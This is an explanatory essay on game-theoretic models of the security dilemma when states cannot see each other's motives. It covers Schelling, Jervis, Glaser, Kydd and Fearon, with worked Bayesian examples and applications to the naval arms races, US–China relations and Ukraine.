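# Rational-Choice Models of the Security Dilemma When Neither Side Knows the Other's Motives

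## The security dilemma as a game between players with hidden motives

In a security dilemma, what one side does to make itself safer makes the other side less safe. A country that builds warships to protect its trade can also use them to blockade its neighbour. The neighbour cannot tell what the ships are for, so it may build warships of its own. When each defensive step frightens the other side into taking another, the two are in a spiral, which can end in a war that neither wanted. The idea comes from the study of international politics, where no higher authority enforces promises, but people have also applied it to ethnic groups, criminal gangs and distrustful business partners.

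Frightened or muddled leaders could blunder into such a war. Rational-choice models address the harder question of whether it could also happen between two sides that want only to be safe, make no mistakes in reasoning, and are uncertain only about what the other side wants. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have tried to answer this question with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

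### From Hobbes to the burglar downstairs

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Distrust makes people attack for the sake of safety. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) highlights his explanation of why distrust is so common. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Even a few such people are enough to make everyone aggressive, because those who would otherwise be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" could not survive for long by defence alone and have to enlarge their own power too.

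A century later Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers his share of the stag to a hare, but one who doubts that the others will stay does better to go after the hare. Game theorists call any game with these incentives a stag hunt. Each player does best to show restraint if the other does, and to be aggressive if the other is.

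The political scientist John Herz introduced the phrase "security dilemma" in the title of a 1950 article. A year later, the historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament, emphasizing the viewpoint of someone caught in it, who knows that he means no harm and finds it hard to remember that the other side cannot see into his mind to check. Robert Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces the modern idea to both of them, and further back to Thucydides.

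The economist Thomas Schelling turned the security dilemma into a problem about rational choice. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual fear could trap two players who calculate correctly and understand their situation. In his example, as reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a householder takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is about to, and so on.

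Schelling tried to model how these layers of suspicion could multiply a small danger into a large one, and mostly failed. He gave each player a known probability of attacking even when he ought not to, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for attack. He set the value of peace at 1, of a successful surprise attack at 0.5, of suffering one at −0.5, and of simultaneous attack at 0. If both players have a 20 percent chance of attacking without good reason, both choose to hold fire, and the danger stays at 20 percent each. If one of them has an 80 percent chance, both attack at once. Fear of the other's fear either leaves the danger where it began or makes attack certain, and never raises it part of the way, such as from 20 percent to 35.

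Schelling could produce the gradual build-up by supposing that people shoot from nervousness and that each person's nervousness increases the other's, but he called this physiology. For players who calculate, he produced a similar build-up by giving them warning systems that sometimes raise false alarms and letting each side make its system more sensitive as it grows more afraid.

### Jervis's spiral and deterrence models

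Jervis did more than anyone to bring these ideas into the study of foreign policy. His book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976), contrasted two accounts of how wars start, and Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, restated them compactly. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's fears. The First World War is the pattern case. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing the satisfied powers are to fight, and their offers of compromise strengthen its error because it takes them for weakness. Here the pattern is the Second World War. (Jervis doubted that either war fits its model very well.)

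The two models give opposite advice because threats make matters worse in a spiral, while concessions make matters worse with an aggressor. Jervis thought that people who disagree over the models mostly disagree about a particular country's intentions, which in the 1980s meant the Soviet Union's. If so, a government that does not know those intentions cannot tell which model applies.

He also warned against applying the spiral model to every case of growing hostility. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. The exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, even though it looks like a spiral. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan keep it.

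Jervis explained the spirals that do occur largely by errors of judgment. Leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful assume that everybody else knows it too. According to Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, they therefore conclude that a country that arms against them can have no innocent reason to do so and must be aggressive. The US secretary of state Dean Acheson reasoned this way before a Senate committee in 1949, when he suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty had a guilty conscience. The 1988 article adds that leaders see threats in acts that a neutral observer would find partly cooperative, and notice crises and new weapons more readily than quiet withdrawals of troops.

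Jervis's 1978 definition of the security dilemma does not require errors like these. It requires only that many of the steps a state can take to make itself safer also make others less safe, so even states that reason perfectly could fall into a spiral. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. In *Three Types of Spirals*, a teaching note for a course at MIT, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes spirals that are blunders from those that are tragedies. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its defences threaten others and will provoke them, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe.

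So it is an open question whether any of the tragedy would remain if neither side made mistakes, and answering it requires a model that rules mistakes out.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more players. A game has incomplete information if at least one player knows something about his own payoffs that the others do not. Game theorists model this by giving each player a *type*, a set of motives that the player knows but the other side can only guess at. Most of what follows needs only two types: a security seeker, who prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side, and a greedy type, who would rather exploit the other's restraint.

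Each player starts with a *prior belief*, the probability he gives to each type the other might be. Trust is the probability that the other is a security seeker, and mistrust is one minus trust. When a player observes something relevant, Bayes' rule gives the correct new probability by weighting each type by its prior probability and by how likely that type was to do what he saw. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its neighbour is greedy. A greedy neighbour would build a large fleet 90 percent of the time, and a security-seeking one 30 percent of the time. If the neighbour builds the fleet, the weight for the greedy type is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the weight for the security-seeking type is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so mistrust should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent. The government has become much more suspicious without any bias, though it still thinks the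 neighbour is probably a security seeker.

The last part of the model is a standard for rational play. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. A *Bayesian equilibrium* extends this to hidden types with a set of strategies, one for each type, in which every player does as well as possible given the others' strategies and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. It must include strategies even for types that may not be present. I may be a security seeker, but you do not know that, so your best choice depends partly on what I would have done had I been greedy.

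Players in a Bayesian equilibrium meet a demanding standard of reasoning and have none of the failings that Jervis described. If two security seekers still fight in such an equilibrium, bad reasoning cannot be the cause.

### The basic game

The simplest version of the dilemma comes from a survey of the field by two economists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, let two players choose once, at the same moment, between restraint and aggression. For a security seeker (they call this type "normal") the payoffs are:

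| | The other is restrained | The other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 1 | −l |
| **Aggression** | g | 0 |

Mutual peace has a payoff of 1 and mutual conflict has a payoff of 0, which fixes the scale. The first-strike advantage, g, is the payoff from attacking a restrained opponent. It must be below 1 because a security seeker, by definition, prefers mutual peace to exploiting the other player. The second-strike disadvantage, l, is the loss from showing restraint while the other player attacks, and it is above 0. If both players had these payoffs and knew it, they would be playing a stag hunt.

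Neither player knows the other's motives, and each may be facing a greedy type ("bad", in the survey), who is always aggressive. Each player assigns its own probability to the other being greedy, and the two types are independent. Both of these levels of mistrust are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Schelling made the same assumption about his probabilities of irrational attack, because without it the modeller would have to specify what each player guesses about the other's fear, then what each guesses about those guesses, without end.

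Mistrust is the only kind of ignorance in this game. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misperception" more narrowly than Jervis did, to mean that one side acts with restraint but the other observes aggression. They use "misunderstanding" to mean that one side doesn't know what the other has observed or how much the other trusts it. Neither misperception nor misunderstanding can arise when both players move only once and at the same time.

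Can two security seekers keep the peace? Suppose a security seeker expects the other player to hold back if that player is a security seeker too, and gives probability μ to facing a greedy type. Restraint then pays 1 with probability 1 − μ and −l with probability μ. Aggression pays g with probability 1 − μ and nothing otherwise. Restraint is at least as good if

(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g,

which rearranges to

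μ ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

The right-hand side is the highest level of mistrust at which holding back is still rational for a security seeker. It depends on how the loss from aggression against a peaceful opponent, 1 − g, compares with the loss from restraint against a greedy one, l.

Take g = 0.5 and l = 1. The limit is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Around that point the choice looks like this:

| Mistrust | Restraint pays | Aggression pays |
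|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| one third | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A player with a mistrust of 0.4 thinks the other is probably a security seeker, but attacking is still its best choice. In the fleet example, a single piece of news raised the government's mistrust from 20 to 43 percent, which would have been enough to push it past the limit.

The limit depends on the payoffs. If being caught off guard is four times as bad, so that l = 4, the limit falls from one third to one ninth. If l stays at 1 and striking first becomes nearly as good as peace, with g = 0.9, it falls to one eleventh. These payoffs represent geography and military technology. Jervis thought the harm from being exploited drove the dilemma most, and compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the Channel, could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself.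 Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure. Schelling's game is the special case in which g and l are equal. In his example both are 0.5, which puts the limit at one half, so peace could survive a 20 percent danger but not an 80 percent one.

At a mistrust of 0.4, each security seeker could expect 0.2 if they all held back, even though some players are greedy. If they all attack, each gets 0. They still attack, because each could get 0.3 by attacking while the others held back. With these payoffs, the same is true of every level of mistrust between one third and one half. The security seekers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best to be aggressive whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint. A binding agreement would solve the problem, but nobody in international politics can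 enforce one. Schelling noticed the same pattern in his own game.

This is enough to produce tragic conflict, meaning conflict between two security seekers. Suppose the players are calibrated, so that the probabilities they state match how often the events occur, and 40 percent of players are greedy. Then 36 percent of all pairs (0.6 × 0.6) consist of two security seekers, and all of these pairs fight.

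### Why trust on one side is not enough

The condition has to hold for both players. Suppose g = 0.5 and l = 1 as before, and everybody knows that player 1 is a security seeker, but player 1 assigns a probability of 0.4 to player 2 being greedy. Player 1 will attack, since 0.4 is above the limit. If player 2 is also a security seeker, it has no doubts about player 1's motives, but it knows about player 1's fear and so expects the attack. Player 2 then attacks too, because attacking gives it a payoff of 0 and restraint would give it −1. Even a well-earned reputation for peaceful motives does not protect a country that mistrusts its neighbour. Schelling found the same in his version, where the smaller of the two probabilities of irrational attack drops out of the calculation, so if one player is likely enough to attack irrationally, it makes no difference how unlikely the other is to do so.

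Nor does trust on both sides guarantee peace. Suppose each security seeker expects the other to attack regardless of type. Then restraint pays −l for certain and aggression pays 0, so both attack, and both were right to expect it. This is an equilibrium at every level of mistrust, including zero. Below the limit there are therefore two outcomes that rational players could reach, one in which security seekers keep the peace and one in which they fight. Above the limit only the fighting remains. (Below it there is also an equilibrium in which players randomise, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky set aside.)

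Two security seekers can thus fight for different reasons. They may mistrust each other's motives too much for peace to be possible, or they may trust each other's motives enough but still expect each other not to cooperate, as in a stag hunt where both hunters prefer stag but each hunts hare because he expects the other to. The inequality covers only mistrust of motives. It does not determine which outcome players will reach when both peace and conflict are possible. Much of the later theory tries to determine this by letting the players differ slightly in what they know or by letting one of them move first.

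The model also doesn't specify where the mistrust comes from. The algebra is the same whether the probabilities are the true frequencies of greedy types or only what the players believe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in practice much of the mistrust comes from past violence. They cite Besley and Reynal-Querol, who found that parts of Africa with more conflict between 1400 and 1700 had lower trust and more conflict after independence.

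Scholars who start from something like this game have reached four different conclusions. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, holds that rational spirals occur, since a military buildup should make an unbiased rival more afraid. Baliga and Sjöström argue that even a small fear of meeting a greedy type can lead every type to attack, because it makes the next most aggressive type attack in self-defence, then the one after that, and so on. In later work, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise, Kydd finds that security seekers can often reassure each other even when mistrust begins above the limit, by an early act of restraint that a greedy type would not copy. John Mearsheimer maintains that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, and Jervis adds that even certainty about today's intentions would not guarantee tomorrow's.

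## Glaser's theory of when rational states should compete

The political scientist Charles Glaser starts from the possibility of tragic conflict and asks whether a state that wants only to be safe, but cannot be sure of its rival's motives, should arm or hold back. He worked towards an answer in several articles in the 1990s and gave it in full in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). He argues that the right choice depends on the circumstances, which differ a good deal from one pair of states to the next. Most realists disagree. Realism explains international politics by power and the lack of a world government, and most realists think this lack forces great powers to compete for security, whatever their motives.

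Glaser's theory describes what a rational state should do, which often differs from what states actually do. He summarised it in his university's magazine, GW Research (2011), where he admits that real states are not single, rational decision-makers but assumes they are to isolate the effect of their surroundings. The book's argument is verbal rather than mathematical, but its elements are much the same as the basic game's.

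### Motives, means and information

A state's choice depends first on its own motives. Glaser calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than security, such as prestige or ideology. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he preferred this word to "expansionist", which doesn't distinguish expansion for security from expansion for other reasons. A state that starts a war to seize a neighbour's hills because it fears an invasion through them is expanding, but it isn't greedy.

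Greed and insecurity are separate traits, so a state may have both, one or neither. Jervis's models cover only two of these four combinations. The rival in his spiral model is insecure but not greedy, while the rival in his deterrence model is greedy and secure. Glaser thought the most important omission was the state that is both greedy and insecure.

The second group of variables is material. Power means the resources that a state can turn into military force, relative to its rival's. How safe a given amount of power makes a state depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Suppose an attacker has to spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence. Two states that spend $100 each are both safe, because each needs only about $33 of defence to hold off the other's entire force. If one raised its spending to $150, the other would still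 need only $50. Now suppose that 50 cents of attack overcomes a dollar of defence. A state whose rival spends $100 needs $200 to be safe, the rival then needs $400, and no level of spending makes both safe at once.

It also matters whether the forces that a state needs for defence differ from those it would need for attack. If they differ, a security seeker can protect itself without threatening anyone. Its choice of weapons also tells others something about its motives, since a state planning conquest would need the other kind. Glaser took both of these ideas from Jervis, who combined them into four possible worlds:

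| | Attack and defence need the same forces | Attack and defence need different forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | The most dangerous world: states can protect themselves only by threatening others | Aggressors tend to give themselves away, but even security seekers may want offensive weapons |
| **Defence is easier** | Each state's arms worry the others, but all of them can be safe | The safest world: states can defend themselves without alarming anyone |

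The third variable is information, chiefly what the state knows about its rival's motives and what the rival knows about the state's. States are almost always uncertain about each other's motives, but more so in some relationships than in others. In Glaser's example, the United States worries far more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's existing nuclear arsenal, because it is confident that Britain is a security seeker.

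### How arming can make a state less safe

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains how buying weapons can make a state less safe even when its rival reasons perfectly. If a state buys tanks, which can be used to defend its border or to cross it, its rival becomes less able to defend itself and buys tanks too. Jervis's explanation stopped roughly there, and Glaser points out that it is incomplete. If the rival's tanks merely offset the first purchase, the state has wasted its money and lost a temporary advantage, but it is no less safe than it was at the start.

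A state can end up worse off because of the kind of weapons it builds. In the 1970s the United States began putting several nuclear warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union did the same. Each missile could then threaten several enemy missiles in their silos, rather than one at most, which made striking first more attractive. In *Fear Factor* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Glaser writes that these weapons left America's land-based missiles more vulnerable and soured relations with the Soviet Union. He thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed them.

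Arming can also make a rival harder to deter by giving it a new reason to expand. A rival that can no longer defend its border well has more use for a buffer zone beyond it, or for land whose resources would support a larger army. It may now attack for safety, even though it is no greedier than before. Glaser's 1992 article adds that insecure states are less willing to compromise, behave more confrontationally in crises, and have more reason to start a preventive war, a war fought now to avoid a worse one later.

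Finally, the rival may decide that the state is greedier than it had thought. Jervis had said that governments that cannot infer motives from weapons tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is bad reasoning, because evidence that fits a greedy state and a security seeker equally well should not change a rational estimate. A purchase of tanks should raise the rival's suspicion only if a greedy state would be more likely than a security seeker to make it. For this to be true, the rival need only think that the state may already have felt safe, because a security seeker that felt safe would not have needed the tanks. Kydd's arms-race model gives the mathematics. Even a rival that doesn't suspect greed may conclude that the state demands a very high level of security, which is also alarming.

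How suspicious the rival should become depends on whether the state needed the weapons. Glaser's 1992 article distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs to protect itself from those that are optional. Optional forces are stronger evidence of greed but not proof, since a government may buy them to trade away in arms-control talks or to satisfy its own generals. A security seeker may need offensive forces to defend distant allies it has promised to protect, to retake land it expects to lose at the start of a war, or to help deter an attack by threatening a counterattack. Glaser sees this kind of inference in China's reaction to the "pivot to Asia", in which President Obama moved more American forces to the region. China believed that the United States already had more than enough forces there for its stated purposes, so it took the move as a sign of hostility.

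### When to arm and when to hold back

A state deciding whether to arm must weigh these effects against the protection the weapons provide. Restraint avoids provoking a frightened rival but may tempt a greedy one. If defence is easy, the state loses little by being wrong about its rival, so it can hold back even when its trust is fairly low. It needs much more confidence to hold back when attack is easy, because a mistake could then be fatal. In the basic game, easier attack raises both the gain from striking first and the loss from being struck, so peace breaks down at a lower level of mistrust.

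States can also agree to limit their arms. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each side's safety depended on its ability to retaliate after an attack. Missile defences around one country would have weakened the other's ability to retaliate, which makes them threatening weapons in Glaser's terms even though they can't hurt anyone directly.

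An arms race can be dangerous and still be a state's best option if staying out of it would be more dangerous. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser therefore judges an arms buildup by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself, and does not count it as a mistake just because war followed.

One part of the theory does not fit the basic game. In that game a security seeker always prefers mutual peace to exploiting the other side, so g, the payoff from attacking a restrained opponent, stays below 1. Glaser argues that this preference depends on the opponent. Even a pure security seeker would be safer after taking territory from a neighbour it knows to be greedy, or after weakening that neighbour. In effect, g rises above 1 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that a player's payoffs should not change with the opponent's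 type. He conceded that a better version would need a game with several periods, where taking land in one period makes a state safer in later ones.

### The United States and China

Glaser's main contemporary case is the rivalry between the United States and China. In his 2011 summary, he first supposes that both are security seekers and argues that they could still go to war, but that material conditions make it unlikely. The Pacific Ocean makes it very hard for either to invade the other, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive an attack and deter one. Relations at the time were also fairly good, so neither had much reason to assume the worst about the other's motives. He concluded that the prospects for peace were "quite good", provided that neither side, and especially the United States, read too much into the other's military growth.

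Glaser saw Taiwan as the major exception, and it takes up most of the discussion of China in his 2024 essay. China regards the island as part of its territory, while the United States opposes settling the question by force and maintains its ability to defend the island. Glaser wrote that this is not strictly a security dilemma, because the two countries disagree about what the status quo should be. It behaves like one, but the usual remedy of relying on defensive weapons fails. Even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan threaten China, because they make the island harder to coerce and might encourage it to declare independence. In 2024 Glaser saw no option between strengthening the US commitment, which would risk a major war, and ending the commitment to use force, which might invite an invasion.

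The difference between offensive and defensive forces helps ease the security dilemma only when the two sides roughly agree about who owns what. If they disagree, defending one side's claim means attacking the other's.

### Whether states would follow the advice

In his book, Glaser judges three arms races to have been mistakes: Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with several warheads. He argues that each state made itself less safe when it had better choices.

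Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, uses this record to argue against the theory. He doubts that the offence-defence balance is a useful concept or that states can meaningfully signal their intentions, but he sets those doubts aside and accepts Glaser's view of the past for the sake of argument. He asks why great powers that have so often behaved recklessly would start to follow Glaser's advice now. Glaser does not explain what would change their minds. The first states to follow the advice would also be surrounded by others that did not. A state in that position could not count on deterrence, since a reckless rival may attack without good reason, or on its allies to react in time. Its safest course might be to become much stronger than every other state, and even to consider preventive war against a rising power.

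The first complaint shows only that states may ignore the advice, not that the advice is wrong. The second is more serious, because the book limits its advice to states "facing a rational adversary". The theory could cover reckless rivals if a state counted the chance of recklessness together with the chance of greed, much as Schelling's players did with irrational attack. A state that judged this combined chance high enough would arm. But Mearsheimer acknowledges a problem with his remedy of building up overwhelming power, which is that it will frighten a state's reckless neighbours and may make them more aggressive.

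Mearsheimer goes too far when he also says that Glaser gives up any claim to explain how states behave. Glaser says in his summary that the theory is meant to help explain the past as well as guide policy, and in the book he applies it to the end of the Cold War and to Hitler's decision to seek control of Europe. To that extent, the historical record is evidence for or against the theory.

Some historical evidence counts against Glaser's theory. The 1997 article mentions the political scientist James Fearon's finding that the frequency of war over long historical periods does not follow the offence-defence balance as the standard theory predicts. Defenders of the theory can answer that leaders act on what they believe the balance to be. Van Evera argued in 1984 that European governments went to war in 1914 because they thought conquest would be easy, when machine guns and trenches made it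 hard. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because historians then have to establish what leaders believed as well as what their weapons could do.

Rosato (2026) challenges Glaser in the recent *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, which finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, Glaser's variables make little difference in practice. But counting arms races cannot settle the dispute, because Glaser expects many of them to be mistakes. The critics would need to show that in cases such as the three Glaser condemns, restraint would have left the state in more danger.

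### Whether greed is the real cause

Glaser treats the political scientist Randall Schweller's objection as the serious one. In a 1996 article, Schweller argued that conflict comes from greedy states. If every state wanted only to be safe, none would have anything to fear, so there would be no dilemma. If a greedy state does exist, the others are right to fear it and face an ordinary problem of defence against an aggressor.

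Glaser's first reply is that the dilemma needs only uncertainty about motives. A state can't see whether its neighbour is greedy, so it may arm against one that is not. This answers Schweller for any particular pair of states, but greed remains part of the explanation. If states' beliefs are calibrated, their mistrust has to match the real frequency of greedy states, so they would have no reason for mistrust in a world that had never contained any. Schweller is therefore right that greed has to exist somewhere, but the fear of it can cause conflict between two states even when neither is greedy.

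*The Security Dilemma Revisited* also questions whether certainty about motives would be enough for peace. A state that seeks only security may still attack out of fear. To feel safe, its neighbour would have to know both that the state seeks only security and that the state does not fear it.

The dilemma also remains when one state is greedy, because greedy states can feel insecure too. Historians who blame Germany for the First World War often point to its desire for expansion. Glaser replied in 1992 that this is not enough to refute the spiral model. The historians would also have to show that insecurity was not the reason Germany wanted to expand.

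Glaser's 2024 essay focuses on these mixed states, which he thinks probably include America's main rivals. Russia may have invaded Ukraine both because it believes that Ukraine should belong to it and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. If so, Glaser thinks, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up on expansion might only have delayed it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead held out the prospect of membership while leaving Ukraine outside, which seems to him to have combined the drawbacks of both. He notes that such readings depend on disputed judgments about the facts.

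A rival that is both greedy and insecure calls for strong deterrence that threatens it as little as possible. Glaser observed in 1992 that much the same policy suits a state that does not know whether its rival is greedy or merely afraid. He has since become more doubtful about restraint. In 1997 he thought restraint might still be worthwhile against a greedy and insecure state, since calming its fears could make up for the lost military strength. In 2024 he judged that restraint alone would probably be too risky.

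### Two types and two actions

In *Two States, Two Types, Two Actions*, his 2011 review of Glaser's book, Fearon questioned whether international politics can be reduced to greedy states and security seekers that either compete or cooperate. Glaser has a fair answer about the types, since he says he uses two for simplicity and the book also considers states that differ in how determined they are to change the status quo. As early as 1992, he described greed as a matter of degree.

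The objection about actions is harder to answer. Governments decide each year how many weapons to buy, and decide separately whether to use them. Glaser's own argument about optional weapons depends on how much a state buys and of what kind, and a choice between competing and cooperating cannot represent those differences.

In a 2011 draft called *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon built a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and their weapons accumulate over time. This detail reveals a danger that a single choice between restraint and aggression hides. Fearon points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that arming to deter a rival makes the status quo less valuable. Because the state must keep paying for deterrence, a war that might end the expense becomes more attractive. This danger doesn't depend on doubt about motives. In most of the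 2011 draft, each state knows what the other wants, so Fearon says little there about whether a rational rival should take a buildup as a sign of greed.

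## When a military buildup makes a rational rival more afraid

Glaser argued that a buildup should raise a rational rival's suspicion only if a greedy state would be more likely to build than a security seeker. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd worked out when this is so and found that it depends largely on how frightened the builder was. He also asked whether a peaceful state could do anything to prevent such suspicion.

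### The order of play

In Kydd's model, chance makes each of two states either greedy or security-seeking, and each learns only its own type. Each then receives a private report, not sent by the other state, that labels its rival as greedy or security-seeking. The report is more likely to be right than wrong, but it can mislead in either direction. Kydd thinks of it as the product of a state's own intelligence gathering, though he adds that states might come to such differing beliefs in other ways. A state is fearful if its report labels the rival as greedy and trusting if the report labels the rival as security-seeking. Combining a state's type with its report gives four kinds of state, comparable to Glaser's four combinations of greed and insecurity.

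With these reports, a state knows neither the other's motives nor which report the other received, so it cannot tell how afraid the other is of it. In the basic game, a state is uncertain only about the other's motives, because each side's mistrust is common knowledge.

In the first round, the states can build weapons and attack. In the second, they can only attack, since there is no later war in which to use new weapons. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the model as noisy signals about the opponent followed by something like the basic game played twice. Kydd gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, because without it two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

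The model has several equilibria. In the one that produces spirals, only trusting security seekers hold back in the first round. Greedy states build, and fearful security seekers also build to protect themselves.

### What a rational observer learns from a buildup

Suppose one state in five is greedy and four reports in five are correct. Of 100 possible rivals, 20 are greedy, and the reports correctly label 16 of them as greedy. The other 80 are security seekers, and the reports wrongly label 16 of those as greedy too. A state with a bad report should have a mistrust of 16/32, or 50 percent, and a state with a good report 4/68, or about 6 percent. If security seekers build when their mistrust is above one third, which was the limit in the basic game with g = 0.5 and l = 1, only the fearful ones, those with bad reports, will build.

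Now consider a security seeker that sees its rival build. A greedy rival would have built for certain. A security-seeking rival would have built only if it had received a bad report about the observer. The observer knows that such a report would be false, and one report in five is false, so the probability is 20 percent. For a trusting observer, Bayes' rule gives a new mistrust of

0.06/(0.06 + 0.94 × 0.2) = 0.24.

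The same calculation for a fearful observer gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 percent.

| Observer | Mistrust at first | After the rival builds | After the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusting** | 6% | 24% | 0% |
| **Fearful** | 50% | 83% | 0% |

Both observers have become much more afraid without making any mistake. If the rival holds back, all their fear disappears, because only a trusting security seeker would hold back.

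However, a rational observer cannot expect to become more afraid on average. The trusting observer in the example sees about a 25 percent chance of a buildup, which would raise its mistrust to 24 percent, and a 75 percent chance of restraint, which would reduce its mistrust to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 6 percent, the observer's initial level of mistrust. Fear that rises whatever the rival does is a sign of bias. Unbiased states can still fall into a spiral in some cases, but in others the same reasoning makes them less afraid.

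When both states are in fact security seekers, there are three possibilities:

| Reports the two states receive | How often | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Both good** | 64% | Neither builds, and each learns that the other is a security seeker |
| **One good, one bad** | 32% | The fearful state builds, then sees the other hold back and loses its fear; the trusting state's mistrust rises to 24% |
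| **Both bad** | 4% | Both build, and the mistrust of each rises from 50% to 83% |

Peace can survive the second case, which Kydd calls a downward spiral. The trusting state's mistrust is still below one third, and that state knows its own restraint has calmed the builder if the builder is a security seeker. A large enough buildup could still endanger peace by making a surprise attack more harmful, which would lower the one-third limit. Only the third case is a tragic spiral, in which two misinformed security seekers confirm each other's fears.

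A tragic spiral also requires greedy states to be fairly common. If only one state in twenty were greedy, a bad report would raise mistrust to 17 percent, which is below the limit of one third, so no security seeker would build.

Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that although trustworthy states sometimes come into conflict, an outside observer who sees a conflict should become more convinced that the states involved are untrustworthy. In the example, both sides build in about 32 percent of all pairs of states, and only 8 percent of the pairs that build consist of two security seekers. An observer who knows only that both sides are arming should therefore raise the probability that either one is greedy from 20 to 52 percent. If nine reports in ten were correct, the share of races between two security seekers would fall to 2 percent.

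Kydd expects real conflicts to follow this pattern, and he expects tragic spirals to be a small share of them that shrinks as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the two sides interact repeatedly and neither can tell how the other has interpreted its actions.

### Why the builder's fear matters

The observer's conclusion depends on one number, the probability that a security seeker in the builder's position would have been frightened enough to build. Call it f. If greedy states always build, an observer whose mistrust was μ should revise it to μ/(μ + (1 − μ)f) after seeing a buildup. For an observer that starts at 20 percent:

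| Chance that a security seeker would have built (f) | Mistrust after the buildup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 20% |

The last row describes an observer who knows that the builder was frightened. Any frightened state would have built weapons, whatever its motives, so this observer learns nothing about whether the builder is greedy. In the first row, the observer is sure that the builder had nothing to fear and should treat the weapons as proof of greed.

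This is why Kydd needed the second level of uncertainty. If everyone knew that security seekers were frightened, they would all build, and building would change nobody's beliefs. If everyone knew they were not, none would build, and two security seekers could not start an arms race. A spiral between security seekers requires one state that builds out of fear and another that thinks the builder is probably not afraid.

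Jervis described leaders who know they are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it too. In Kydd's model, this error amounts to setting f at zero. In the earlier example, the correct value of 0.2 raised a trusting observer's suspicion from 6 to 24 percent. Setting f at zero would have raised it to 100 percent. The psychological account is therefore still needed alongside the model, which shows how much of the alarm would remain without the bias, an amount that depends on the case.

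Kydd applies the model to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. The historian Jonathan Steinberg used the phrase "Copenhagen complex" for a German fear that the British would destroy the new fleet in harbour without warning, as they had attacked Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet a century before. A British government that knew how strong this fear was should have treated each new battleship as weaker evidence of German ambitions than a government that regarded the fear as absurd.

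Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, reaches a similar result with a different model. In a short extension of the draft, each state knows whether it is greedy but not whether its rival is. Each starts with one unit of weapons and can build another. Suppose a unit costs a tenth of a year's resources, the future is worth nine years' resources, and a state with one unit has a 70 percent chance of losing to a greedy rival with two. A security seeker that doesn't build then loses, on average, its mistrust × 0.7 × 9 years' resources. It should build if this loss exceeds 0.1, which happens when its mistrust is above 1.6 percent.

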